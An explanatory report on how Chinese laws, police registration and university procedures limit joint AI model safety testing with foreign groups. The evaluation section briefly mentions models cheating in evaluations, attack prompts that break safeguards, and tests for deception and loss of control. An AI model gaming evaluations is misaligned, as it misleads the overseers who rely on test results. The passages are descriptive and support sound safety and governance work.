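# Chinese legal and political limits on scientists' cooperation with foreign AI safety groups

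## Model testing, the foreign groups and the Chinese bodies involved

Scientists in mainland China test advanced AI models for many of the dangers that also worry researchers abroad, including help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, deception, and loss of human control. If they run such tests with a foreign partner, or tell that partner about their own tests, they come under Chinese rules on foreign nonprofits, data, state secrets, technology exports and travel. Most of these rules took their present form after 2014, when the government began drafting a law requiring foreign nonprofits to register with the police, and officials wrote most of them for purposes other than AI. There are also unpublished instructions that outsiders know only from press reports. Scientists also hold back out of caution, which observers abroad can mistake for compliance with a rule or instruction.

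### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards. The simplest kind is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that software gives to the model and scores. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft guidance covering only this type, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In red-teaming, people or other models try to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Agent tests place the model in a simulated computer system and record what it does over many steps. Uplift studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. NIST also has a draft on uplift studies, which is open for comment until February 2027.

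DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that the Mandarin term for "safety" also means "security", and that Chinese policy thinking about "AI security" is older than the international safety field. Chinese tests reflect this. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes the Fangsheng platform of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry. The platform checks a model's answers for gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", and apparently also for "appeals for rights" by the AI itself. Two partners who agree to compare safety scores may therefore have measured different things.

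### What partners might exchange

Public benchmarks are the easiest thing to share, since anyone can download them. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published one called SALAD-Bench that covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Private test questions are harder to share. Evaluators keep them secret because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability being tested, and because a good question about pathogens may itself reveal dangerous information.

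Scores are easy to send, but they can be sensitive if they show that a leading domestic model will help with a weapon. Logs, the full record of what the testers asked and what the model did, are much more useful to a partner who wants to check the result. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in its evaluations, which a score alone does not reveal. But logs can also contain personal data, a company's confidential instructions to its model, or the working steps of a cyberattack. Attack prompts, the inputs that break a model's safeguards, are as useful to an attacker as to a developer trying to repair the model.

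Access to the model itself can mean an ordinary paid account, an unreleased version or a version without its safeguards. Anyone who holds the weights, the model's trained parameters, can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so outsiders can test these open-weight models without any exchange with the developer. NIST lists tests of two such models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and the American testers needed nothing from either company to run them. Cooperation matters for what developers haven't released, such as unreleased models, internal test records and employees' knowledge.

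Staff share that knowledge through visits, which may need permission from an employer or an authority. Cooperation can also include grants, computing time or air fares. The police can become involved over a grant even when the test is harmless, because Chinese law regulates funding from foreign nonprofits whatever it pays for.

### The foreign partners

The foreign partner's legal type determines which Chinese rules apply first. A nonprofit such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is an overseas NGO. The official English text of the Overseas NGO Law, Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法(英译文本)* (2018), covers foundations, think tanks, social groups and other nongovernmental nonprofits lawfully set up abroad. Groups from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan also count as foreign, according to ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law*. To work in the mainland, such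 a group needs either a registered representative office or a filed temporary activity with a Chinese partner.

Article 53 of the same law makes an exception for foreign schools (including universities), academic organisations and research institutes in natural science and engineering. They follow other state regulations when they cooperate with Chinese bodies of those same kinds. Because both sides must qualify, the exception does not clearly cover a foreign university that wants to test a model with a Chinese company. It also does not clearly cover an independent nonprofit that calls itself a research institute but spends half its time on policy.

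A foreign company does not meet the definition of an overseas NGO because it works for profit, but a charitable foundation set up by the company would fall under the NGO law. Contracts and the rules on data and technology exports govern the company's dealings with a Chinese lab. Companies do consider testing one another's models. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

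Government bodies also fall outside the NGO definition, but cooperating with them is politically harder. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September 2026 presidential order that told agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The center was then renamed CAISSI, though NIST's news list still shows both names. Its mandate, published on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes assessing "adversary" systems, looking for backdoors in them, and coordinating with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also tests some American models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's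 *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Because the mandate is public, Chinese officials can see that a professor who sent the center test logs would be sending them to a body that works with the US military and intelligence agencies.

Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to continue discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would not require either government to let the other test its models.

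### The Chinese partners

Public universities are the most natural partners for a foreign nonprofit. Article 16 of the Overseas NGO Law lets a group without an office carry out temporary activities only with state organs, people's organisations, public institutions and social organisations, and a public university is a public institution. Public universities are also politically supervised. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) observe in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, their study of China's AI safety institute, that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials.

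State-backed labs do much of the relevant technical work. Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluates models for severe risks, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) has been a main host of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the United States put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, which bars organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Non-commercial contact remains lawful, but the line between such contact and a banned transfer is unclear in a subject as technical as AI.

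Private companies have the unreleased models that evaluators most want, but they are not on Article 16's list of eligible Chinese partners. A foreign nonprofit with no office in China therefore cannot name DeepSeek or Alibaba as its partner for a temporary activity and would need an eligible body, such as a university, in that role. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that seventeen companies endorsed safety commitments in December 2024 that include red-teaming and external oversight. The commitments are voluntary, and DeepSeek, which had signed them, was absent from a slightly expanded version in July 2025.

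### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. It debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Eight institutions founded it: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last two are under the industry ministry.

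Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of well-connected people, above all at Tsinghua. They include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner; Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council (China's cabinet); and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be bidding to become the national institute. A coalition spared the government from choosing a winner, but DigiChina noticed that two new municipal safety institutes, one in each city, were missing from the list of members.

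How these bodies are organized matters to anyone who hopes to run a test. The British and American institutes are government offices with their own staff, and they test models under agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three such agreements in May 2026, which provide for evaluations before release. CnAISDA is closer to the Canadian and French institutes, which divide the work among existing institutions, and the last word of its Chinese name means "network" rather than "association". In 2025 AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff or budget. Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would test models itself; its main job was to represent China abroad, while several members ran evaluations under their own names.

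By July 2026 CnAISDA had become more active as a host. It organised a closed-door evening in Shanghai on evaluation and standards for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), an account by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The technical work presented there came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the account still calls CnAISDA a "collaborative network".

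CnAISDA has a loose tie to the government. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government backs it, but none of these accounts describes it as having the power to approve a data transfer, an export or a trip. A foreign group that agreed on a joint test with CnAISDA would still need a member institution to carry it out, and that member would have to seek permission from its own superiors, who differ from one member to the next. CnAISDA has also not brought China into the joint tests that other countries' institutes run. China was not among the ten founding members of their international network in November 2024, and it is not among the nine participants that UK AISI names in the network's third exercise, on AI agents.

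### Who decides what

No single Chinese office approves a joint model test. The decisions fall to several bodies:

- The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police, registers overseas NGOs' offices and takes the filings for temporary activities, mostly through its provincial bureaus. It can inspect premises, question people and stop an activity, and NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law* lists it as the law's principal drafter.
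- The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service, investigates suspected espionage. It does not license tests, but the Overseas NGO Law gives the departments in charge of national security a share in supervising foreign groups.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the security assessments that decide whether certain data may leave the country. These cover large volumes of personal data and "important data", meaning data that could affect national security or the public interest if someone leaked or misused it.
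- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) decides on licences for technologies in the export catalogue, the list of those whose transfer abroad China bans or restricts.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology manages science agreements with other governments and joins MOFCOM in reviewing technology exports. The Ministry of Education supervises universities, including their foreign exchanges.
- University Party committees lead public universities, above the president. They decide on senior appointments and major projects, and their view can settle whether a sensitive foreign project goes ahead.

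### The ranks of Chinese rules

These bodies act on texts that differ greatly in legal authority. The Legislation Law ranks the published ones, and China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) is an English version of the law. Internal rules and unpublished instructions fall outside this ranking, though they may affect a researcher's daily work more.

| Kind of rule | Who issues it | Published? | Example |
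|---|---|---|---|
| National law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Always | Overseas NGO Law |
| State Council regulation | State Council, by an order the premier signs | Always | Regulations on technology imports and exports |
| Ministry rule | A ministry or an agency such as CAC | Always | CAC's measures on security assessments |
| Internal institutional rule | A university, lab or company | Sometimes | A university's procedure for foreign-funded projects |
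| Unpublished instruction | An official or Party body, in a closed document or by word of mouth | No | Travel guidance to AI company staff, as the press reports it |

A national law overrides a State Council regulation, and a regulation overrides a ministry rule. Rules from different ministries have equal force, so if CAC and the education ministry issued conflicting rules on the same matter, the State Council would decide between them. New rules do not apply to earlier conduct unless applying them retroactively would better protect people's rights. On paper, a 2026 rule should not make a lab liable for test logs it lawfully sent abroad in 2023.

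The most important limit here is in Article 91, which bars a ministry from reducing citizens' or organisations' rights, or adding to their duties, without grounds in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Broad laws make this requirement easy to meet. A statute that requires everyone to protect national security, for example, leaves a ministry much room to define what protection involves.

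A university can set stricter rules for its staff than any ministry does. For instance, it can require internal approval for a foreign workshop that no law restricts, and an employee who ignores the requirement risks their career but not prosecution. Unpublished instructions are even harder to deal with. A citizen or company can write to the Standing Committee to recommend a review of a State Council regulation that seems to contradict a law, but they cannot submit an instruction they have never seen. When a Chinese lab turns down a joint test without giving a reason, its foreign partner usually cannot tell whether an official told it to refuse, an internal rule required it, or the lab's managers chose not to find out whether the test was allowed.

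## 2014–2017: foreign nonprofits come under police registration

The Overseas NGO Law, which took effect on January 1, 2017, is usually the first published rule that a foreign nonprofit has to deal with if it wants to test a model with a Chinese university. Before then, most such groups had no clear legal status in the mainland. According to ChinaFile's *The Origins of China's New Law on Foreign NGOs*, many worked unregistered through local partners, and others registered as commercial companies. Nobody knew how many there were. Scholars' estimates ran from 1,000 to 6,000, and China Development Brief, which had published the first directory of such groups in 2005, later reported an estimate of more than 7,000.

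### Why the police ministry wrote the law

Government departments began drafting the law on foreign nonprofits in late April 2014. That December, Yang Huanning, a vice minister of public security, presented the draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. In his speech, printed in the Standing Committee's gazette (2016), he told the legislators that foreign nonprofits had grown in number and had helped Chinese public welfare, and that the Communist Party's leadership had called for closer management of them. He did not name any threat in the speech.

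Mark Sidel, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sees security as the main reason for the law. His *Securitizing Overseas Nonprofit Work in China* says that the Party's new National Security Commission assigned the police ministry to draft it in 2014 and wanted it done quickly. The gazette partly supports this account, since the commission's office helped settle the later drafts and sent officials to the meetings that reviewed them. Kuo's (2025) interview with Sidel in *Transcript* lists the "color revolutions", the Arab Spring and domestic anxieties among the influences that had changed official thinking.

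Chinese nonprofits register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, so putting the police in charge of foreign ones was a deliberate departure. Made in China Journal's *The Foreign NGOs Management Law* interpreted this as a sign that officials saw these groups as a possible danger to stability, and doubted that the police ministry could manage them with no experience of civil society. However, in 2015 President Xi Jinping acknowledged the "positive role" of foreign nonprofits and promised legal protection for those whose work benefits the Chinese people, in remarks quoted by Conventus Law.

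The bill changed over three readings. Early drafts required a police permit for every temporary activity. Some legislators, government departments and scholars objected that there were too many such activities and that permits would disrupt normal exchange, so the final law requires a filing instead. Legislators also dropped a five-year limit on offices and a rule that foreigners could make up no more than half of an office's staff. In return, they tightened financial controls and gave the police new powers, including a blacklist.

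Article 53, the exception for certain academic exchanges, was added at the last stage of drafting. The second draft, which the legislature published for comment in 2015, covered any nonprofit, nongovernmental organisation set up abroad. Legislators, ministries and members of the public complained that this was too broad, and some wanted ordinary exchanges between schools, hospitals and similar institutions to stay under existing rules. On April 25, 2016, the legislature's Law Committee proposed the exception and a slightly narrower definition, which gives foundations, social groups and think tanks as examples. Sidel explains that Chinese universities wanted to keep their older approval channel through the Ministry of Education and the State Council, partly because they hoped to keep some distance from the security forces. He calls the exception the only significant amendment, but the change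 from permits to filings seems significant too.

The Standing Committee passed the law three days later, by a vote of 147–1–1 according to NPC Observer. *New law adopted on overseas NGOs* (Cao, 2016), a China Daily report, described the law's aims as helping foreign groups operate legally and combating activity that might harm national security. The legislature has amended the law once, in November 2017, in a package of changes to eleven laws headed by the Accounting Law. A Japanese translation updated by the Japan External Trade Organization in March 2026 lists no later amendment.

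### Opening a representative office

The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities* (2016), in its official English version, sets out two lawful ways for foreign nonprofits to operate in the mainland. The more permanent is a representative office. Under Article 10, the applicant must exist lawfully abroad, be able to bear civil liability, have a charter that serves public welfare, and have done substantive work abroad for more than two years, which rules out a safety group founded last year.

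The applicant then needs a supervising body, an official organisation that agrees to sponsor it. The police publish directories of eligible sponsors by field. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) gives the example of the China Association for Science and Technology, which might suit a technical group. Once the sponsor agrees, the group has 30 days to apply to the police, who have 60 days to decide and may ask outside experts to assess the application. The application includes proof of premises and funding, and a statement that the proposed head of the office has no criminal record. A notary and then a Chinese embassy or consulate must certify documents from abroad, according to the Guangdong Provincial Public Security Department's *Guide for the Registration of Representative Offices and Submitting Documents* (2023).

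After registration, the office must give its sponsor a plan and budget for the next year by each December 31, and a report on the past year by each January 31. It must file the plan with the police within ten days of the sponsor's approval. It must file the report with them by March 31, with accounts audited by a Chinese firm, and publish it on the police website. The office may work only on the subjects and in the area named in its registration. An annual plan suits a training programme better than model evaluation, because testers can't know in December which models developers will release the following autumn. However, the law lets an office change its plan in special circumstances if it tells the police at once.

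The sponsor's legal duties help explain why officials hesitate to sponsor foreign groups. Article 40 makes the sponsor responsible for guiding and overseeing the foreign group and for helping the police investigate it. Under Article 51, the sponsor's staff can face legal liability if they neglect those duties. A department that sponsors a foreign AI group takes on this risk and may get little in return.

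### Filing a temporary activity

A foreign group without an office in China can run a temporary activity for up to a year with an eligible Chinese partner. The partner must get any approval that state rules require of it, then file documents with the police at least 15 days before the work begins. The documents include a written agreement, the budget, the source of the money, the partner's bank details and proof of the approval. Both sides must send the police a written report within 30 days after the activity ends. They can sign a three-year research agreement, but the partner has to file again every year.

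ChinaFile's *Temporary Activity FAQs* quotes a Beijing police official who explained the procedure to foreign groups in November 2018. The Chinese partner fills in an online form, which then goes to its superiors for a seal. The official warned that late filing had caused many refusals. One foreign group told ChinaFile that its documents took several weeks and cost more than $1,000 in fees.

ChinaFile knew of no filing that the police had openly rejected because of its content. Filings were more likely to stall earlier, when a group could find no willing partner or the partner's superiors would not sign. A joint test that fails in this way produces no official refusal, so the lack of recorded refusals is weak evidence of how many projects officials would allow.

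The law doesn't define "activity". Officials familiar with its application told ChinaFile to consider whether the foreign group is paying, whether it will publicise the event or results, and whether the foreign participants act in its name or as private individuals. An unpaid project can still count. By these criteria, a foreign nonprofit probably needs to file for an unpaid evaluation that it plans to announce as its own work with a Beijing university, but probably not for informal advice that one of its employees gives a friend there.

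The police can stop a filed activity if they think it breaches Article 5. That article protects national unity, security and "national and social interests", and bars foreign groups from running or funding profit-making or political activities.

### Money and penalties

Article 22 controls how money enters the mainland. An office must use the bank account it has reported to the police. Money for a temporary activity must go through the Chinese partner's account, and the partner must keep separate books for it. Legislators extended the rule to Chinese partners and individuals in the final days before the law passed, because some saw a gap in supervision. A foundation therefore can't pay a professor's personal account for work on a filed project. The law does not mention free computing time or free access to paid models, which are common forms of support in AI research.

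Article 9 bars a group with neither an office nor a filing from carrying out activities in the mainland, or from commissioning or funding anyone there to do so on its behalf. The ban includes disguised arrangements. Article 32 bars organisations and individuals in the mainland from accepting such commissions or funding.

Article 46 punishes foreign groups that operate without registering or filing. City-level police can shut the activity down, confiscate the money and property involved, and warn the people directly responsible or, in serious cases, detain them for up to ten days. Chinese participants face the same penalties if they "knowingly" cooperate, which in the Chinese text means knowing that the foreign group has not registered or filed. A professor who knew this but sincerely believed that no filing was necessary might still be punished.

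Article 47 lets police detain people for up to 15 days for more serious conduct, even if it is not a crime. This covers illegally obtaining state secrets, funding political activities, and spreading harmful information that endangers national security or harms national interests. On one possible reading, a published finding that a leading Chinese model helps with weapons could count as information that harms national interests, and the article has no exemption for accurate research. This example is hypothetical.

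If the police revoke a foreign group's registration or ban its activity, the group cannot open an office or run a temporary activity for five years. The police ministry can also add a group to the "unwelcome list", which has no time limit, for conduct under Article 47. Foreign staff may also be deported. Lesser faults, such as working outside the registered area or missing an annual report, usually bring a warning or an order to suspend work. In early 2025, a lawyer at the Chinese firm JunHe wrote in Conventus Law that the authorities had already penalised some foreign groups, but he named none.

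### Companies, governments and meetings abroad

The Beijing police official confirmed that neither private companies nor individuals can be the Chinese partner for a temporary activity. Yet the ban on accepting money from an unfiled foreign group applies to every organisation in the mainland. A private AI developer can therefore be punished for joining an unfiled project that it had no power to file itself. It can still supply a model to a project that a university has filed, if the agreement describes its part and the police don't object. Article 16's list of partners applies only to groups without an office, so a foreign nonprofit with an office has more freedom to deal directly with a developer. Even then, officials could treat free testing of a commercial product as support for a profit-making activity.

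The law excludes foreign companies and government bodies, but not independent nonprofits working for them. If CAISI or a foreign AI company hired such a nonprofit to run tests in Shanghai, the nonprofit would still need an office or a filing. ChinaFile found it unclear whether social enterprises and agencies linked to the United Nations count as overseas NGOs.

The law governs activities inside mainland China. Legislators added the word "domestic" to its Chinese title in April 2016 to make that clearer. A workshop in Singapore needs no filing under this law, even if half the participants come from Beijing. The Law Committee also decided that the law would not cover Chinese scholars who hold posts in foreign scientific and academic organisations or take part in their events. Other state rules apply to them.

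Funding for such a meeting is harder to classify. If a foreign foundation buys a scientist's air ticket to Singapore, it is funding something that happens in Singapore, which the plain wording of Article 9 doesn't cover. If the same foundation pays a Beijing laboratory to run evaluations and present them at the workshop, some of the work happens in the mainland and the ban applies. Remote work falls between these cases. An engineer in London who tests a Chinese company's public model over the internet seems to be acting in London, whereas a London nonprofit that directs a team of students in Shanghai by video call has people working for it in the mainland. The statute addresses neither case. The rules on travel, data and secrets still apply to Chinese participants when they meet abroad, whatever the host's legal form.

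### Whether Article 53 covers an independent tester

Article 53 exempts exchanges among schools, hospitals, academic organisations and research institutes in natural science and engineering, but lawyers immediately found its limits unclear. Hogan Lovells' *China's New Law on Foreign NGOs* asked whether the article would only confuse the institutions it was meant to help, and National Law Review said it was unclear how broadly officials would interpret "exchanges or cooperation". Officials tried to reassure educational institutions, but after a question-and-answer session with the police ministry, the British Council's *Ministry of Public Security Gives Rare Commentary on Controversial Foreign NGO Law* (2016) said officials could still apply the law broadly.

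Universities clearly count as schools, but an independent nonprofit that employs engineers to test models and publishes its methods has to argue that the exception covers it. It can say that model testing is research in engineering technology, and that the law does not require a research institute to belong to a university or a state. However, Article 2 names think tanks as overseas NGOs, and many AI safety groups combine testing with policy advice. The drafting history also favours a narrow reading, because the people who asked for the exception were thinking of ordinary exchanges between schools and hospitals.

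A foreign nonprofit may find it easier to qualify as an "academic organisation", depending on how the Chinese phrase is read. The grammar allows it to mean academic organisations of any kind or only those in natural science and engineering. The Guangdong Provincial Public Security Department uses the narrower reading in its English guide. A learned society for computer scientists would qualify under either reading, but an institute that studies AI policy might not qualify under Guangdong's.

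The exception may also cover only exchanges between organisations of the same type, such as a foreign school and a Chinese school, which is how ChinaFile understands the article. The text lists the same types of organisation for each side but does not explicitly require the two to match. If officials require a match, an independent institute could use the exception with a Chinese laboratory but perhaps not with Tsinghua University.

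A purely technical institute working with a Chinese university or research laboratory has a reasonable case for exemption under Article 53. A group with a large policy programme has a weak case, and a foundation that only gives grants has almost none. The Chinese partner can ask for advice, which Article 35 requires local departments to provide, but the law doesn't make that advice binding on the police. Most partners would have good reason to file, since their staff risk detention if they wrongly assume a project is exempt. From 2018, universities required police filing and their own approval for many projects that Article 53 had appeared to exempt.

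Exempt bodies must still respect Article 5. The official English translation of Article 53 wrongly states that the authorities shall investigate violators for "criminal liability". The Chinese text has 法律责任, "legal liability", which can include administrative penalties where no crime has occurred, as well as criminal ones. Where the drafters meant criminal liability, in Articles 47 and 52, they wrote 刑事责任. The translators made the same mistake in Article 51, on officials who neglect their duties. An English reader might wrongly conclude that any exchange found to harm "national interests" is a crime.

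The translation is also misleading in Article 17, where the one-year limit on temporary activities appears in a sentence about disaster relief. In the Chinese text, the limit is in a separate paragraph and covers every temporary activity.

### Registrations since 2017 and Shanghai's easier terms

Far fewer groups have registered offices than were active before the law. The published counts are not quite comparable. Kuo's figure for January 2025 is higher than the law firm Morgan Lewis's for March 2026, most likely because Kuo's includes offices that had closed, while the firm counted only those still open. Batke, an editor at ChinaFile, also counted offices that were still registered.

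| Date | Representative offices | Temporary filings since 2017 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 591 | 3,755 | Sidel |
| June 2022 | 608 | not given | Batke |
| January 2025 | 779 (probably cumulative) | more than 6,600 | Kuo |
| March 2026 | 728 | not given | Morgan Lewis |

Judging by the two counts, the number of existing offices rose by about 120 in less than four years. In 2025, 62 groups opened new offices, the most in five years. Groups have made roughly 800 to 900 temporary filings a year, but the number of groups is much smaller because one group can make many filings.

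Most of this work has little to do with AI safety. By Sidel's count, about half of the offices open in 2021 belonged to business and trade associations. ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China's Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022) put their share of that year's new offices at nearly 80 percent. Hong Kong groups started about half of all temporary activities, and about half of all temporary activities related to education. ChinaFile also concluded that the law was intentionally vague, since this let local officials apply unspoken limits on who could register and on what subjects, without Beijing having to write those limits down.

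Finding a sponsor remains the main obstacle. The police have updated the lists of possible sponsors, and the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau issued new directories in 2021 and 2024, but listed departments do not have to accept anyone. Morgan Lewis reported in April 2026 that sponsors' duties and timelines were still unclear, and that sponsors were reluctant to consent because they worried about liability for a foreign nonprofit's actions.

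Two parts of Shanghai now offer a way around this. In Pudong, rules in force since January 2025 cover foreign nonprofits "of an economic or scientific nature". According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pudong issues regulation to attract intl economic organizations* (2024), a group that opens its office in the city's free-trade zone may ask the zone's administrative committee to sponsor it, and may charge reasonable fees for registered nonprofit activities. An evaluator could perhaps charge a Chinese developer for the cost of a test under that provision.

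Lin-gang, a special development area also in Pudong, went further in January 2026. Its administration will itself sponsor technology groups and help with the paperwork for temporary activities, according to the Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Lin-gang issues new policies for international organizations* (2026). A group that settles there can receive up to 1 million yuan (about $143,000), plus half the cost of a global event, up to 2 million yuan. There is also a reward for groups that involve local companies in writing international industry standards, which might suit an organisation working on common test methods. Groups without an office still need an eligible Chinese partner.

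These terms make it easier for the groups Pudong wants, those that fit its industries, to find a sponsor. The Pudong New Area Commerce Commission counted 46 international economic organisations in the district in *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第030号提案的答复* (2025), a reply to a local political adviser. They included the New Development Bank and the Shanghai office of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body concerned with reactor safety. The association's presence is an encouraging precedent for technical safety work, although nuclear operators invite such bodies in and AI developers may not. In the same reply, the commission promised stronger police supervision of foreign groups' activities. The Shanghai policies do not change the national law's ban on political activities or its penalties.

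No AI safety group with an office or a filed activity appears in these published counts and summaries. This is weak evidence that there are none, because the summaries name only a handful of organisations and ChinaFile's categories for filed work include "technology" but nothing as narrow as AI. A university could also have filed a joint workshop under a title that didn't mention safety. A foreign group that relied on Article 53, or met its Chinese colleagues only in Singapore, would not appear in the police register.

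## 2018–2021: universities apply police filing and internal approval to foreign-funded projects

Article 53 of the Overseas NGO Law left exchanges between foreign and Chinese schools and scientific institutes under older rules, outside the police system. In November 2021 Sidel wrote that this separate channel had almost disappeared. By his account, the police ministry held an intensive series of meetings and training sessions in 2018 and 2019, from the provincial level to below the city level, to bring universities and research institutes under the law. Communist Party committees and the campus security bodies that report to the Party gained power inside universities. Universities then wrote their own rules, which required even a small project to get approval from several levels of Party and academic leaders, pass a check by the campus security body, and undergo review by police and education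 officials outside the university.

Scholars who had hoped for an academic channel that avoided the police now needed both police filing and university approval, and Sidel concluded that this "cuts off most of that exchange". He thought that some non-sensitive research and some personal ties survived. In his short essay, he names no university and gives no count of refused projects, but outsiders can check part of his account against the rules that several universities have published.

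### Police training on campus

Police outreach to universities started before the period Sidel describes. In June 2017 Batke recorded a session at which police explained the law to a university's international offices and some foreign nonprofits. A university representative then went through the university's projects with foreign groups and the procedure for filing a temporary activity. Headlines in ChinaFile's *Non-Profit Sector* show police in Heilongjiang, Jilin, Shanghai and Jiangsu doing similar outreach that month. Police in Hubei had discussed the law at local universities by early August, according to ChinaFile's *Foreign NGO Representative Office*.

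Officials later voiced more suspicion of foreign groups. The China Project's *How China regulates foreign non-governmental organizations* (2019) reproduces a still from a 2018 police video that warned groups about working with foreign nonprofits. In July 2019, during the protests in Hong Kong, the homepage of the ministry's overseas NGO office linked to an article accusing foreign groups of funding "violent rioters" there. Campus officials usually took a milder tone. In January 2019 the security office of Qufu Normal University, in Shandong, marked the law's second anniversary with a campus safety bulletin. The office wrote that the great majority of foreign nonprofits had done China good and that a very small number had endangered or tried to endanger its stability or security.

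### Peking University's procedure

The most detailed university rules on this subject come from Peking University (2020), whose president's council approved *北京大学与境外非政府组织合作活动备案管理办法(试行)*, trial measures on filing joint activities with overseas NGOs, on November 4, 2020. Article 2 repeats the exemption in Article 53 nearly word for word, so a foreign university or engineering institute that works with Peking University stays outside the measures and follows other state rules. However, the international office interprets the measures, so an independent nonprofit that considers itself a research institute would first have to persuade that office that the exemption applies.

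For a foreign nonprofit with no office in China, the professor or department running the project goes through these steps:

1. The organiser collects the documents and fills in an approval form. On it the project leader signs a pledge that the activity won't harm China's unity, security or interests, and accepts all responsibility if it does.
2. The organiser's own department approves the form.
3. The research office for the subject approves it. Natural science and the social sciences have separate offices, and a third office handles technology transfer, technical services and consulting that involve companies or foreign parties. If a project falls under several offices, each must approve it.
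4. The finance office approves it if money will enter the university's account. The university's education foundation does so for donations that it manages.
5. The international office approves it, or a parallel office if the group comes from Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan.
6. The organiser sends a memo to the university leader in charge of the subject and the leader in charge of foreign affairs. The research, finance and international offices sign again on this memo, and after the leaders approve it the international office stamps the police form.
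7. The organiser uploads everything to the police ministry's website. If the police find a fault, the organiser corrects it and repeats the internal approval.
8. Once the documents pass, the organiser books an appointment and takes the originals to the Beijing police's overseas NGO office, which issues a receipt.
9. The international office must have a copy of the receipt at least 15 days before the activity starts, so the visit to the police has to come earlier than that.
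10. Within 30 days after the activity, the organiser reports to the police on what happened and how the money was spent, and sends the international office a copy.

If two different leaders are involved, a funded project in one field needs nine approvals before the organiser uploads anything. The measures set no deadlines for the offices to give these approvals. During the activity, the organiser must keep to the name, place and content on the form, and any change requires another round of approval and an application to the police. This would be awkward for people testing AI models, who often change their questions after seeing the first answers. A broad description of the work would help, if the police accept one.

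The foreign group's documents also take time. A notary in its home country and a Chinese embassy or consulate must certify its proof of legal status, and a nonprofit set up as a company must add proof of tax exemption. In urgent cases, the university can ask the police to accept the proof of legal status later. If several foreign groups take part, each must supply its own set of documents. The document list is inconsistent about translations. One line lets the department make a simple translation of the funding papers and stamp it, but a note at the end requires every foreign-language document to be translated by a qualified agency and notarized.

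If the foreign group has a registered office in China, the project doesn't need a police filing, but most of the university's internal requirements still apply. The organiser must get the university's approval and send a form to the police and the international office ten days before the project starts.

A professor who skips the procedure faces public criticism within the university and an order to correct the violation. The professor may also face disciplinary action and may have to cover the university's losses. These penalties are in addition to those in the Overseas NGO Law.

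Peking University's procedure has the many layers and outside police review that Sidel describes. It doesn't mention a Party committee or a campus security office, although some of the required signatories may be Party officials. The police form has a box for the opinion of the authority above the Chinese partner, but the procedure doesn't include a separate application to the Ministry of Education.

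### The guest exception

Article 10 of the same measures spares the organiser a full filing when the university invites people from a foreign nonprofit to a short meeting or visit. It sets four conditions:

- Every host and organiser is a Chinese university.
- The Chinese side provides the money, and the foreign nonprofit gives no financial support.
- The two sides have signed no project contract or cooperation agreement for the event beforehand.
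- Documents that come out of the event publish nothing in the nonprofit's name.

The conditions on money and documents resemble two of the three tests that ChinaFile reported officials using for temporary activities: who pays and who publicises the event. Peking University is more relaxed about the remaining test, in whose name the foreigners act, because a guest can attend openly as an employee of the nonprofit.

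The condition on hosts matters a great deal in AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI are research institutes, so a safety workshop that Peking University co-hosts with either of them, or with a company, does not meet the condition as written. Article 10 has no explicit rule on whether these organizations may send speakers to an event that the university hosts alone, but nothing in it prohibits that.

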